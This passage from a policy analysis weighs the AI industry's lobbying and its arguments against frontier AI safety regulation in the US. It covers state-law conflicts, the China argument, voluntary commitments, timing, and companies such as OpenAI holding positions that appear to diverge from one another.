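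The prospect of campaign spending can also influence officials. In December 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If an official drops a bill for fear of such a campaign, spending records will not show that influence.

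The side with more money does not always win. Many technology companies wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously.

### The main arguments for looser rules

Companies complain most often about conflicting state laws. The complaint is reasonable in principle, because a small developer cannot employ lawyers for fifty sets of rules. The problem is still modest for frontier safety, because the three state laws are similar and their main duties fall on large companies. A developer that meets the strictest incident-reporting deadline also meets the others. The industry can reply that this lets the strictest state make rules for the whole country, and that later laws may conflict. These are good reasons for a national standard, but they do not show that it should be loose.

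The argument about China is harder to assess because it can be made against almost any rule. Trump used it against a voluntary review, and Wei and colleagues found that companies regularly used it with policymakers. To make the argument useful, its supporters have to specify how long a rule would delay a release and what the country would get in return. A 90-day wait is a long time if the best Chinese model is only a few months behind, but requiring a company to publish a safety framework hardly delays a release. Some safeguards help the US compete, since an American company that fails to protect its model weights may lose its lead to China. Supporters of the argument reply that small delays add up and that officials rarely remove rules. They are right that an assessor should consider the combined burden of the rules.

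Sacks and others also argue that voluntary measures are enough. Developers already test their models without a federal law, and in 2025 Anthropic activated costly protections that no statute required. But Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what companies had promised the White House in 2023, and Anthropic later withdrew its pledge to pause. If companies already do what a law would require, complying should cost them little, which weakens their case against the law. Their best reply is that a law also brings paperwork and lawsuits, and that lawmakers may add to it later. A narrow law that required only the practices leading companies have already adopted could address much of this objection. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought large companies might even want such a law, because it would force their competitors to spend as much as they do.

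Finally, companies warn against writing rules too early. Nobody knew in 2023 that the most worrying models of 2026 would be agents that can hack, and a detailed law from that year would have tested for the wrong things. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who act in haste have to rely on dominant technology companies for expertise, which makes capture more likely. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue against waiting, because a government without rules will write worse ones in a panic after a disaster. Both risks are real, and they favor rules that depend little on current technology, such as duties to report incidents. They also favor letting an agency update technical tests, although lobbyists would target an agency with that power too.

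*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator. It predicts that schools, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose work AI threatens would put pressure on the regulator, and it describes technology companies as unusually unlikely to seek rules that shut out competitors. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that safety campaigners can also distort policy by focusing officials mainly on harms, which gives lobbyists an opening to shape the resulting rules. An assessor should therefore ask the same questions about campaigns for stricter standards as about lobbying for looser ones.

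### Disagreement within the industry

AI companies lobby for different policies. According to Semafor, OpenAI supported the May order that Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed. It was also pushing for state regulation, with the White House's permission, according to Semafor's sources, even though Trump had signed an order against burdensome state laws. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill that requires yearly outside audits. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules.

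Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies might support regulation out of sincere concern for public safety, because they want predictable rules, or to embarrass a competitor. Some critics suspect that large developers want rules that small ones cannot afford to follow. One interviewee doubted this for frontier models, reasoning that a company that can spend a billion dollars to train a model can also pay for compliance.

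A company's support for "mandatory regulation" at the national level can amount to a call for looser rules, because a weak federal law that displaced stronger state laws would leave the company with fewer duties than before. OpenAI's position in September is hard to judge without knowing which models the rules would cover, who would check compliance, and whether stricter state laws would survive. Its backing for the Illinois audits is better evidence that it accepts outside scrutiny, because that bill contained a specific duty. However, the auditors check the company against a framework it writes itself.

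A company's leaders may also fund political efforts that conflict with its stated policy. Brockman helped to fund a committee that fights AI regulation while OpenAI, which he helps to run, was asking for some. He may have given as a private citizen who disagrees with OpenAI's policy, or OpenAI may benefit from having allies on both sides. Outsiders cannot tell which, but a legislator who hears from both the committee and OpenAI will reasonably wonder how hard OpenAI would fight for the rules it says it wants.

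Trade associations make it even easier for a company to hold two positions. Wei and colleagues heard that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that large members have more control over what the associations say. Chamber of Progress, whose backers include Google, Amazon and Meta, lobbied against SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It later said that the bill's successor, SB 53, "does not impose any meaningful safety duty". The newsletter treats this statement as proof that the industry got what it wanted, but it could also be a complaint that the law creates paperwork without making anyone safer. A member company can clear up the doubt by saying publicly whether it agrees with its association and which duties it would accept instead.
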